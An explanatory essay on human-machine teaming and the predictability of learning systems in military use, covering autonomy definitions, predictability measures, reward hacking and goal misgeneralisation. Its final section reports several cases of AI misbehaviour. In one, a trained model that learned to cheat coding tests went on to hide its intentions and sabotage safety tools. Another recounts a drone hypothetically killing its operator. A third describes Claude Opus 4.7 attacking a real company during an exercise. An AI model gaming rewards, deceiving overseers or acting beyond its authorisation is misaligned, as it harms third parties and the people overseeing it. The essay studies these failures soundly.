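# Human-machine teams and the unpredictability of learning systems in military and security use

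## Human-machine teams and systems that learn

In human-machine teaming, people and machines that can act with some independence adjust to each other as they work on a shared task. Examples include a fighter pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside, and an analyst working through possible targets with software that keeps reordering the list. Armed forces want such teams because machines cope better with volume, speed and repetition, while people are better at reading context. Many of the newer machines are learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules written by a designer.

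### Teammates, tools and autonomy

Researchers have described machines as teammates for decades without agreeing on what separates a teammate from a tool. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a 2022 National Academies report on military AI, uses interdependence to distinguish them. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but they do not form a team, because none of them has a role that the soldier must coordinate with. An AI system can be a teammate only if its work and its partners' work depend on each other and it does some of its work without instruction.

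In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, the think-tank analysts Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) distinguish a teammate from a tool by a feedback loop in which human and machine each change what the other does. For example, an operator sends a drone into defended airspace under rules of engagement that limit its actions. The drone then classifies possible targets by itself, and its reports change what the operator does next. Artillery has no such loop, because a gunner can predict the result within some margin of error and never has to account for anything the gun generates by itself. On this account, a machine stops being a tool at about the point where its operator can no longer predict its output.

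The line between tools and teammates is hard to apply in practice. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* quotes one test, under which tools handle inputs rather than goals and act only on direct instruction. Yet Brookings also counts airline autopilots and MAGIC CARPET, a US Navy landing aid, as early examples of teaming. Landing on an aircraft carrier normally takes hundreds of small corrections. With MAGIC CARPET, the pilot holds the flight path, the computer makes most of the adjustments, and the pilot's own corrections fall to single digits. By the quoted test, MAGIC CARPET looks like a very good tool rather than a teammate.

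Some researchers would drop the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it leads people to expect more than designers can deliver, and he prefers terms like "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves the person. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI of its day fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word "team". It pointed out that armed forces have long worked with animals and that calling something a member of a team does not give it equal authority.

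Teaming also differs from automation and from autonomy. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats autonomy as a higher level of automation: an automated machine depends on outside control, while an autonomous one operates independently. The National Academies committee asks two more useful questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier ordered to act only on command has little autonomy over that action, while a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy over that one action.

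Autonomy and learning can occur separately, although the military systems that cause the most concern combine them. Safe mode needs no learning, because an engineer can write it as a rule. A trained program that labels photographs for an analyst has learned its whole job but takes no action itself. Kaushal and colleagues do not count a machine that runs without human involvement after design and launch as teaming, because the human and machine no longer depend on each other.

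### Written rules and trained behaviour

Suppose an army wants a small drone that can fly through a damaged building without hitting anything. An engineer could write rules telling the drone to stop when its laser rangefinder reads less than two metres ahead, turn towards the side with more room, and carry on. Or the engineer could let the drone learn from simulated flights. The engineer would build thousands of virtual rooms and set a score that rises with distance covered and falls with every collision. The program would then fly millions of times, and after each batch of flights an algorithm would slightly adjust the program's parameters towards whatever scored better.

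Now put each drone in front of a large pane of glass. Most of the laser light passes through, the rangefinder reads the distance to the far wall, the rule never applies, and the first drone flies into the window. It is a bad drone. But anyone who reads the rule and knows a little about lasers can foresee the crash without leaving the desk. The second drone has no such line to read. Its training may have picked up on reflections or window frames, so that it slows down in time, or it may have picked up on some quirk of the simulator that real windows lack. The engineer has to fly it to find out. (Hand-written software surprises people too, especially when it runs to millions of lines, so the difference is one of degree. It is still a large one.)

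Supervised learning is one of the three kinds of training that matter most here. People label many examples with the right answer, such as "tank" or "lorry" for an image, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match theirs. Developers typically use this method to build software that recognises targets. It is less reliable for objects or views unlike any in the examples.

The second drone learned through reinforcement learning, in which the designer supplies a score instead of right answers. The program tries different actions and keeps those that raise the score. This can produce skills that no designer could have written out, but it leaves open how the machine will earn the score.

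Language-model agents build on systems like those behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when other software runs the commands it writes. A person sets the goal, but nobody writes the steps in advance. After each command, the software returns the result and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or someone stops it.

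Training can end before a machine enters service or continue afterwards. A frozen model no longer changes in use unless its maker updates it. With continued learning, the system keeps adjusting itself in the field, so an operator who trained with it in January may find that it behaves differently in June. Brookings warns that such changes can be extensive enough to make earlier testing irrelevant.

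Freezing a model stops further learning from changing its behavior, but the model can still meet a situation that its training never covered. A frozen language model can also act differently from one day to the next, since its output depends on the text it receives, including any notes from earlier work. Frozen models also change abruptly when developers update or replace them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* explains that the service buys the software that flies its new combat drones separately from the aircraft. Six companies compete to supply this software, and the Air Force wants to be able to run any of their programs on any of the airframes and update them quickly. A pilot could therefore keep the same uncrewed wingman but find it running another company's software.

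### Military uses in late 2026

Those drones belong to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the most prominent American attempt to fly uncrewed aircraft with crewed ones. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot over a Nevada test range commanded an MQ-20 Avenger drone from a tablet, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In May 2026 the drone's maker announced a later test with an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force awarded production contracts for two types of aircraft. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000.

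In July an aircraft from the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that the decision to release a weapon remains with a human operator. It also quotes the general in charge of the programme as saying the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." Both descriptions can be true if the pilot makes that decision and the machine carries out the other steps. How much the pilot has to anticipate then depends on what those steps include, which the Air Force did not specify. It also did not disclose how much of the software comes from training.

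Drones that guide themselves to a target have spread fastest in Ukraine. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides there, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of them depend on a radio link to a pilot, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation reduces that dependence, and CSIS calls both functions routine in Ukraine.

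It is less clear whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded one that handles everything from route to strike by itself, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But in the same analysis, CSIS calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and says Russia is already fielding such systems. The first, more cautious statement seems safer to rely on.

Targeting support software combines reports from many sensors and helps staff decide what to strike. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a recent push to use AI-powered systems in large operations, including those in Venezuela and Iran. Maven does not fire weapons, but people act on what it shows them. CSIS argues that command software should itself count as a weapon once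 it can choose targets and order strikes without an operator.

Cyber agents work inside computer networks, where they can search for flaws and intruders and, in offensive use, break into other systems. They have no physical body to watch, and they can act faster than a person can read what they are doing. The Pentagon is now planning an Autonomous Warfare Command that spans the physical domains. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported new deadlines in December for the command.

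### In, on and out of the loop

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive also called Directive 3000.09, essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The definition depends on what the human does, not on how the machine acquired its behaviour, so a weapon that runs on hand-written rules and one that learned in simulation fall into the same category.

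Outside legal texts, people usually describe human control of weapons in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must choose or approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive calls such weapons operator-supervised and exempts some of them from its senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against salvos too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation.

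These labels fit the official categories only loosely. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target, even though that person may be unable to call it back. Here "in the loop" describes only the choice of target.

Contrary to common belief, US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive when the department revised it. Even before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves the appropriate level open, and it does not apply to cyber capabilities. President Trump ordered an update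 in June 2026. In the debate that followed, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse its subcategories.

### The problem of anticipation

Whatever their role, people working with a machine need some idea of what it will do next. Someone who approves strikes one by one needs to know when a recommendation is likely to be wrong. A supervisor on the loop has to recognise trouble early enough to stop it, and a commander who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled has to anticipate its behaviour before launch. A pilot with an uncrewed wingman must also adjust her own flying to its next move. The National Academies committee judged that human-AI teams will not outperform people or machines working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI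 system. A NATO working group that the committee cites made the ability to predict a system's behaviour a condition of meaningful human control.

People predict a machine's behaviour from a mental model, a working picture of what it can do, will do and gets wrong. A manual and an instructor can supply much of that picture if designers wrote the machine's rules, but if the machine learned its behaviour in training, people have to build most of the picture by watching it. An operator who has seen a trained drone clear two hundred rooms has good grounds for expecting it to clear another like them. She has much weaker grounds the first time a room has a glass wall, and nothing may warn her that this room is different. A machine can also be predictable in one sense but not another, since it can do its job as consistently as it did in testing and still have effects that nobody foresaw in a particular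 place. Both kinds of prediction are harder for the teammates and supervisors of a learning system, because they cannot work out its behaviour from its design and its past record may not cover the situation they face.

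## What predictability means

People who write about military AI use "predictable" in two senses, and a weapon can be predictable in one sense but not the other. Holland Michel (2020) calls these technical and operational predictability in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs its function as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's actions and their effects in a particular place, time and mission.

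Some weapons already in service are predictable only in the technical sense. An anti-radar loitering weapon circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar signal, then dives on the source. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that such a weapon may work as designed every time even though its user does not know which radar it will attack, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby.

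The ICRC divides predictability slightly differently, into knowing the outcome of using a weapon (the broad sense) and knowing the process by which the weapon works (the narrow sense). It argues that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning also makes the process less predictable. Technical predictability is a separate concept, since a tester can establish that a neural network repeats its test results without knowing how it reaches them.

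In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" The definition covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones, so unpredictable behaviour need not be an error. A system can do exactly what its design implies and still produce a result that nobody wanted or could have foreseen at deployment.

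### Who has to predict

Whether a system is predictable depends on who is predicting and when. A designer wants to know, before training ends, what behaviour a given score or set of examples will produce. A tester wants to know whether good results will hold up on new inputs. A commander decides hours or days ahead whether to use the system, and cares about its effects over a whole area. An operator may care only about the next ten seconds. Civilians also have to predict what the machine will do, but they have no manual or briefing.

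Self-driving cars show how unpredictability can affect bystanders. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, or GCSP (2026), the largest category of their crashes probably comes from false detections, in which the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist and the driver behind runs into it. Other vehicles hit the car from behind in 50 percent of self-driving car crashes, against around 30 percent for human drivers. Nobody knows for certain what causes the false detections, though some evidence points to shadows. The driver behind has little reason to expect the braking, because the road ahead looks clear.

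*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this dependence on the predictor into a formal definition. Take a family of predictors with a fixed budget of data, computing power or time. Before each case, a predictor gives a probability *p* that the system will succeed. The result *v* is then 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the predictor's penalty is the squared gap between the two. The system's unpredictability is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve:

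unpredictability = minimum over predictors of the average of (*p* − *v*)²

A mean squared error of zero means perfect prediction. For a biased coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, no predictor can get below 0.21 on average, because some of the uncertainty comes from the coin itself. But a richer family of predictors can find patterns that a simpler one misses. A tester with a year of flight logs may find a drone quite predictable, while a sergeant with one afternoon of training does not.

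A system that always fails also scores zero on this measure. Predictability is therefore not worth much by itself, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes trading it off against performance.

### Reliability, understandability and explainability

The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how often a system fails. This differs from predictability because, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out, a failure can itself be predictable. For example, a radio that cuts out in every tunnel is unreliable, but its user can predict when it will fail.

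An anti-personnel mine has a simple mechanism and may explode every time something above a certain weight presses on it, but nobody knows in advance who will step on it or when. An engineer can predict how the fuse will behave, and the commander who lays the mines can predict that enemy patrols will avoid the path, but a farmer who ploughs the field ten years later cannot predict an explosion. The ICRC links this unpredictability to the indiscriminate harm that led states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Mines do not learn, so replacing learned behaviour with simple rules does not guarantee operational predictability.

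*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, dividing it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It defines predictability narrowly, as how well an agent's stated confidence indicates its performance. Its measure of consistency is closer to technical predictability. The measure is (2*s* − 1)², averaged over the tasks, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed on a given task. An agent that always succeeds at five tasks out of ten and always fails at the other five scores 1, while an agent with an even chance at every task on every attempt scores 0, although both are 50 percent accurate.

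Understandability is how far a person can grasp why a system does what it does. Explainability is whether the system, or a tool attached to it, can explain its workings in a way a person could grasp. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) treats both as parts of transparency, alongside predictability and reliability, and warns that many such explanations are approximations. One common method trains a second, simpler model to imitate the outputs of the first, then explains the simpler model. That explanation may be clear but still fail to describe what happened inside the original.

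Explanations also tend to come after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver its parcel, where the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it afterwards. People can also predict things they do not understand; sailors, for example, used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

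Understanding matters most where the record runs out. It lets people foresee failures that have not happened yet, like the rule-based drone's crash into the window. (Whether the explanations that current tools produce actually help users in this way is a separate, experimental question.)

### Equal accuracy, unequal teams

Suppose two image-recognition systems each make 1,000 decisions and get 50 wrong, so both are 95 percent accurate. One makes all its errors in the 100 cases with fog, while the other's errors are spread evenly across all conditions. Each system works with an analyst who has time to check 100 decisions and who, for simplicity, corrects every error among them.

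With the fog-prone system, the analyst checks the 100 foggy cases and removes every error. With the scattered system, she doesn't know which cases to check, so she picks any 100, finds about 5 errors and leaves about 45. To be sure of removing the rest, she would have to check the other 900 decisions, and the machine would save her no work.

She does not need to know which of the foggy pictures the system got wrong. She knows that it gets half of them wrong, so its output in fog is no better than a coin toss. The formal measure reflects the difference between the two systems. For the fog-prone system, the best forecast is certain success in clear weather and even odds in fog, which gives an average penalty of 0.025. For the scattered system, the best forecast is a 95 percent chance of success every time, which gives an average penalty of 0.0475.

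Suppose nobody has told the analyst about the fog. Her best forecast for the fog-prone system is then also 95 percent every time, its unpredictability to her rises to 0.0475, and her 100 checks find about 5 errors, although the machine has not changed. The better team's advantage came from the analyst's mental model, which she has only if somebody tested the system in fog, noticed the pattern and passed it on.

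The fog-prone system can be worse when fog is common. If 400 of next month's 1,000 cases are foggy, it will make about 200 errors. The analyst can check only 100 of the foggy cases, so about 150 errors will remain, far more than the scattered system would leave. An enemy who learns about the weakness may also be able to imitate fog with smoke.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example of six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an expected performance of 62.5 percent. One does worse as roads become more winding and another as fog thickens, so forecasting either car's performance takes only one measurement. Two more require both measurements. For the remaining two, no simple rule based on bends and fog predicts performance.

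Real systems often resemble that last pair, at least in part. In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous military systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can anticipate, because conditions in the field will not match the data from development and testing. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors. If testing shows that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over, even if its average performance is excellent.

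The machine's own confidence scores might also help the analyst choose which decisions to check. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two properties of such scores, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Discrimination means that successes get higher confidence than failures. If the scattered system reported 95 percent confidence in every decision, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the analyst would still not know which decisions to check.

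Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. None of the tasks were military, and the confidence scores came from asking each agent to rate itself after it had finished. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that better-calibrated agents will be better at flagging their own mistakes to people.

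### Soldiers and surprise tactics

Soldiers are unpredictable too. A commander cannot say exactly what a soldier will do when a door opens, and a brain scan cannot reveal the soldier's reasons. An image classifier that is no longer being trained will probably respond more consistently to the same picture shown twice than a tired soldier would. This raises the question of why armies should hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers.

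Commanders have a good idea of how soldiers go wrong. People panic, mishear orders, fall asleep and take revenge. A commander has the same kind of mind and can draw on the military's long experience of such failures, and a soldier whose orders no longer make sense can radio back and ask. The ICRC notes that image-recognition systems make mistakes a human never would. A commander's intuition about likely errors is therefore a poor guide to how these systems will fail.

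A flaw in a frozen model is present in every aircraft that runs it, whereas a soldier's odd habit is confined to that soldier. But because the copies are identical, testing one is also informative about all the others. That advantage is lost if the copies keep learning. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, imagines a general who sends 50 autonomous weapons of a well-tried model into urban combat, one of which has already fought in another city and in the desert. If these weapons learn from experience, the model's good record is a weaker guide to how that one will behave than to how the other 49 will. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), goes further and calls it impossible to retest systems that are constantly learning.

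An army sometimes wants its machines to be unpredictable. A drone that always turns left to evade attack will soon get shot down, and a trained system may find a manoeuvre that no enemy pilot has seen. But the friendly pilot flying alongside may not have seen it either, and could turn into the drone's path.

The pilot does not have to foresee the manoeuvre, though. It may be enough for her to know that the drone will stay at least 500 metres from her aircraft and will not fire without her permission. Similarly, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. For systems that people use for their original output, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends predicting whether the result will be acceptable, rather than everything the system will do. Ideally, the enemy can predict neither the drone's manoeuvres nor the limits on its behaviour.

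### Does military use require predictability?

The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who orders the use of force must be able to judge its likely effects beforehand.
2. Once an autonomous system is running, its effects depend on what it does in the circumstances it meets.
3. So anyone who orders its use must be able to predict what it will do in those circumstances.
4. For some learning systems, nobody can.
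5. Armed forces should therefore not use those systems.

According to the ICRC, commanders have to judge effects beforehand both to meet their legal obligations and to control their own operations. In 2021 it therefore called on states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, including any whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Lawyers also ask about the process, and the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

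Much depends on how "sufficiently" is defined. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that predictability is a spectrum, so a ban would have to draw a line somewhere along it. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) calls a focus on predictability "unlikely to reduce awful outcomes" and blames people who fail to make machines act as extensions of human intent. Predictability is insufficient, since a commander who means to shell a market can do it with an entirely predictable gun, but it is still necessary because a well-meaning commander needs to know what the weapon will do.

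The weakest step in the argument is from effects to actions. A gunner can predict how widely shells will scatter but not where each one will land, and armies have long found that good enough. Perhaps bounded effects are good enough for learning systems too, even if nobody can foresee their every action. Blanchard and colleagues point out that hardware and software limit what any machine can do, and that a highly unpredictable system with negligible impact might be acceptable. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a similar legal argument, that the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians restricts when, where and under what limitations armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but does not support a blanket ban.

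Current practice gives this objection some support. Most of the autonomous weapons the ICRC described in 2019 defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles. They attacked objects rather than people, mostly stayed in one place, and ran in autonomous mode for limited periods. Their operators could not predict which projectile the weapon would engage next, and did not need to. The ICRC accepts that limits on task, area and time make consequences more predictable, but it doubts that autonomous weapons can be lawful outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

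An army that relies on bounds on a machine's behavior, rather than on predictions of exactly what the machine will do, still has to predict what it will never do, and where. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls these bounds a validity envelope, meaning the conditions under which the system is likely enough to succeed and forecasts of its success are accurate enough.

Some bounds on a system's behaviour are easy to know. A drone with fuel for 40 kilometres cannot strike something 60 kilometres away, whatever it learned in training. A software fence around the target area is less certain, because it depends on the drone's position data, which jamming can corrupt. A learned tendency to keep away from buildings is weaker still, because the only evidence for it is that the drone kept away from buildings in tests. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) puts the difficulty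 this way: "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". Other bounds depend on the world rather than the machine and can change after they are checked. For example, an area that was empty when a scout surveyed it may have families in it by the afternoon.

A system's average performance does not limit how badly it can fail. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. How much such rare failures matter depends on the weapon the system controls. The IEET paper contrasts a system that fires a machine gun with one that can launch a ballistic missile, and an error rate that might be tolerable for the machine gun could be unacceptable for the missile.

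The bounded-effects argument works best for weapons with limited fuel, small warheads and clear surroundings. It is much weaker for software that only gives advice. Popular Science describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports a very low chance of civilians in a target area. The drone has no warhead and so no direct destructive effects, but soldiers who act on the report may not know that it is faulty or have time to check. A cyber agent has no fuel limit or blast radius to contain its effects. How far they spread depends on what the network connects to, and the people who launch the agent may not know all of those connections.

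## How training produces behaviour nobody specified

Training keeps whatever behaviour raised the score or matched the labels, and nobody has to write down, or even know, what that behaviour is. Some of it will be unspecified behaviour, which no designer wrote down or asked for. People often train machines to get such behaviour, because an engineer who could specify everything a drone should do in a damaged building would have little reason to train one. But training also produces behaviour that nobody would have wanted, and it does so in several ways that call for different remedies.

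### A score that stands in for the aim

Suppose the designers of that drone want it to search the building but reward it for covering distance without collisions. It gains one point for each metre and loses 50 for each collision. A drone that searches every room might fly 400 metres and clip two door frames, scoring 300 points. A drone that circles in the largest room for ten minutes at two metres a second flies 1,200 metres without a collision and scores 1,200 points, so training will favour circling.

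If the designers instead reward the drone for entering new rooms, it may learn to go just inside each doorway and leave. Researchers call this reward hacking. The score matches the real aim for the behaviour its designer had in mind, but nobody has checked whether it does for other behaviour. A program that is more capable or trains for longer tries more kinds of behaviour, so it is more likely to find one that scores well without serving the aim.

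OpenAI saw unintended behaviour in 2016 when it trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course rather than for finishing it, and the agent learned to stay in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. Its boat went in circles, rammed other boats and caught fire, but scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

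The best-known military example is hypothetical. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for withholding permission to fire. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The story illustrates the mechanism, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

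Better evidence comes from an experiment published in November 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks from Claude's own development, some of which had loopholes. For example, a program could quit early with a signal that the automatic tests counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and this affected its other behaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of this.

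The researchers had primed the model with documents describing such cheats, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this would happen unprompted. But it is good evidence that learning to exploit a loophole in one task can change a model's behaviour in others. This is a worry for military software trained on scores chosen for convenience. A targeting aid that earns points whenever an analyst accepts its suggestion will learn to make suggestions that analysts accept, and these are not always accurate.

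### Tactics from self-play

Designers who cannot write good tactics or find a good enough opponent can let a program play against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Each time one side improves, the other faces a harder problem, so training keeps producing new challenges that no person had to invent.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used self-play to train simulated agents at hide-and-seek. Hiders scored by staying out of sight and seekers by seeing them. The arena contained boxes and ramps, but the scoring did not reward touching them. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents' play went through six phases. At first the agents only ran and chased. Then the hiders built shelters out of boxes, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could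 move.

In the next phase, the seekers surprised the researchers by climbing onto a box and riding it across the floor until they could look down into the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box in place. The same training had produced both tactics that would work anywhere, such as using walls and ladders, and a trick that would work only in that simulator.

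In August 2020 a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights with guns. The program, built by a small company called Heron Systems, had won the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, flying straight at the other aircraft and firing just before they passed. US Air Force training rules forbid pilots to do this because the aircraft could collide, so the human pilot had little chance to practise the attack or the defence against it.

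The score was lopsided partly because the contest favoured the agent, which received exact data on its opponent's position. No real sensor supplies such data, and the pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. The result is therefore weak evidence that machines had overtaken pilots by 2020. It is much stronger evidence about how training works, because human pilots avoid head-on attacks out of a fear of dying and because of a rule, and the program had neither reason to avoid them.

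The tactic was not obviously a mistake, either. An air force might want a cheap drone to risk a near-collision for a kill, but be appalled if the same drone did so next to a crewed jet. The contest's scoring did not distinguish between these cases. Learned agents have since flown real fighters with safety pilots aboard, including a modified F-16 in the United States and, in 2025, a Saab Gripen E in Sweden. But they still train mostly in simulation, and until someone tries a new tactic in the air, it can be hard to tell whether it is a sound solution, like the shelter, or exploits a flaw in the simulator, like the box ride.

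### Rules that hold only in training

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test of a robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers spent several days training it on Marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree.

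The robot had apparently learned something like "people are upright shapes that walk", which fitted every example in its training. It then failed to detect anything.

A system can also keep its skills outside training but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A character had to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the character still avoided the monsters and pits expertly, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

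In every training level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same moves. Both rules earned the same score, so more training on such levels could not favour the intended one. Unlike in the boat race, the score did reward the intended goal, but in no level did the two rules lead to different places. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a few percent of the training levels, the character went for it far more often.

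That repair is easy in a video game, but the designers have to know which two rules to separate, and a real task may have thousands of candidates. If every enemy vehicle in the training images stands on a road and every civilian one is parked by a house, a program may learn to recognise roads. A drone that navigates perfectly towards the wrong kind of object is more dangerous than one that gets lost and hits nothing in particular.

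In September 2026 Anthropic described incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during a computer-security exercise. The models were told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model correctly identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but then treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

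That rule would work well in a sealed exercise. Opus 4.7 could plausibly have learned it from such exercises, but this is a guess. Anthropic put more weight on the model's failure to check, and called the attack reckless. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Military trainers could easily create the same problem. Everything inside the boundary of a firing range is either a legitimate target or scenery, so a system trained there can score well without ever checking whether something is part of the exercise.

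### Systems that react to each other

Two systems can each behave exactly as their owners expect and still do something together that neither owner foresaw. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were letting programs set their prices for the same biology textbook. As the biologist Michael Eisen worked out, one program charged 0.9983 times its rival's price and the other charged about 1.2706 times. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

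0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.27

and the book reached nearly $23.7 million before someone intervened. Neither program had a bug. A pair like this runs away whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, and neither seller could find that out by studying his own program.

Armed forces can get into the same kind of loop if each side's machines respond to a move with a slightly larger one. This loop would be harder to predict than the booksellers' loop. If both systems learned their responses, neither program contains an explicit multiplier, and the enemy will not share its system for a joint test.

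The think tank RAND explored this kind of danger in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The players decided how much autonomy to give their systems and used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side intensifies a conflict without meaning to. A government that gives its drones more autonomy to show resolve also leaves itself less time to reconsider.

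RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. A human officer may notice that an enemy ship has turned away a little earlier than it had to, but a program will pick this up only if something in its training made it significant. All this rests on one exploratory game and RAND's judgement, which can show one way escalation could happen but not how often it would happen with real forces.

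CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", a phrase modelled on the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices down and most of the way back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, but nobody has comparable power over two navies. The analysis also mentions the slower risk that defence planners will come to rely on brittle recommendations whose basis they cannot see.

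More recent wargames use language models as players. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight agents act for eight imaginary nations. All five models they tested escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation and that the question should be researched.

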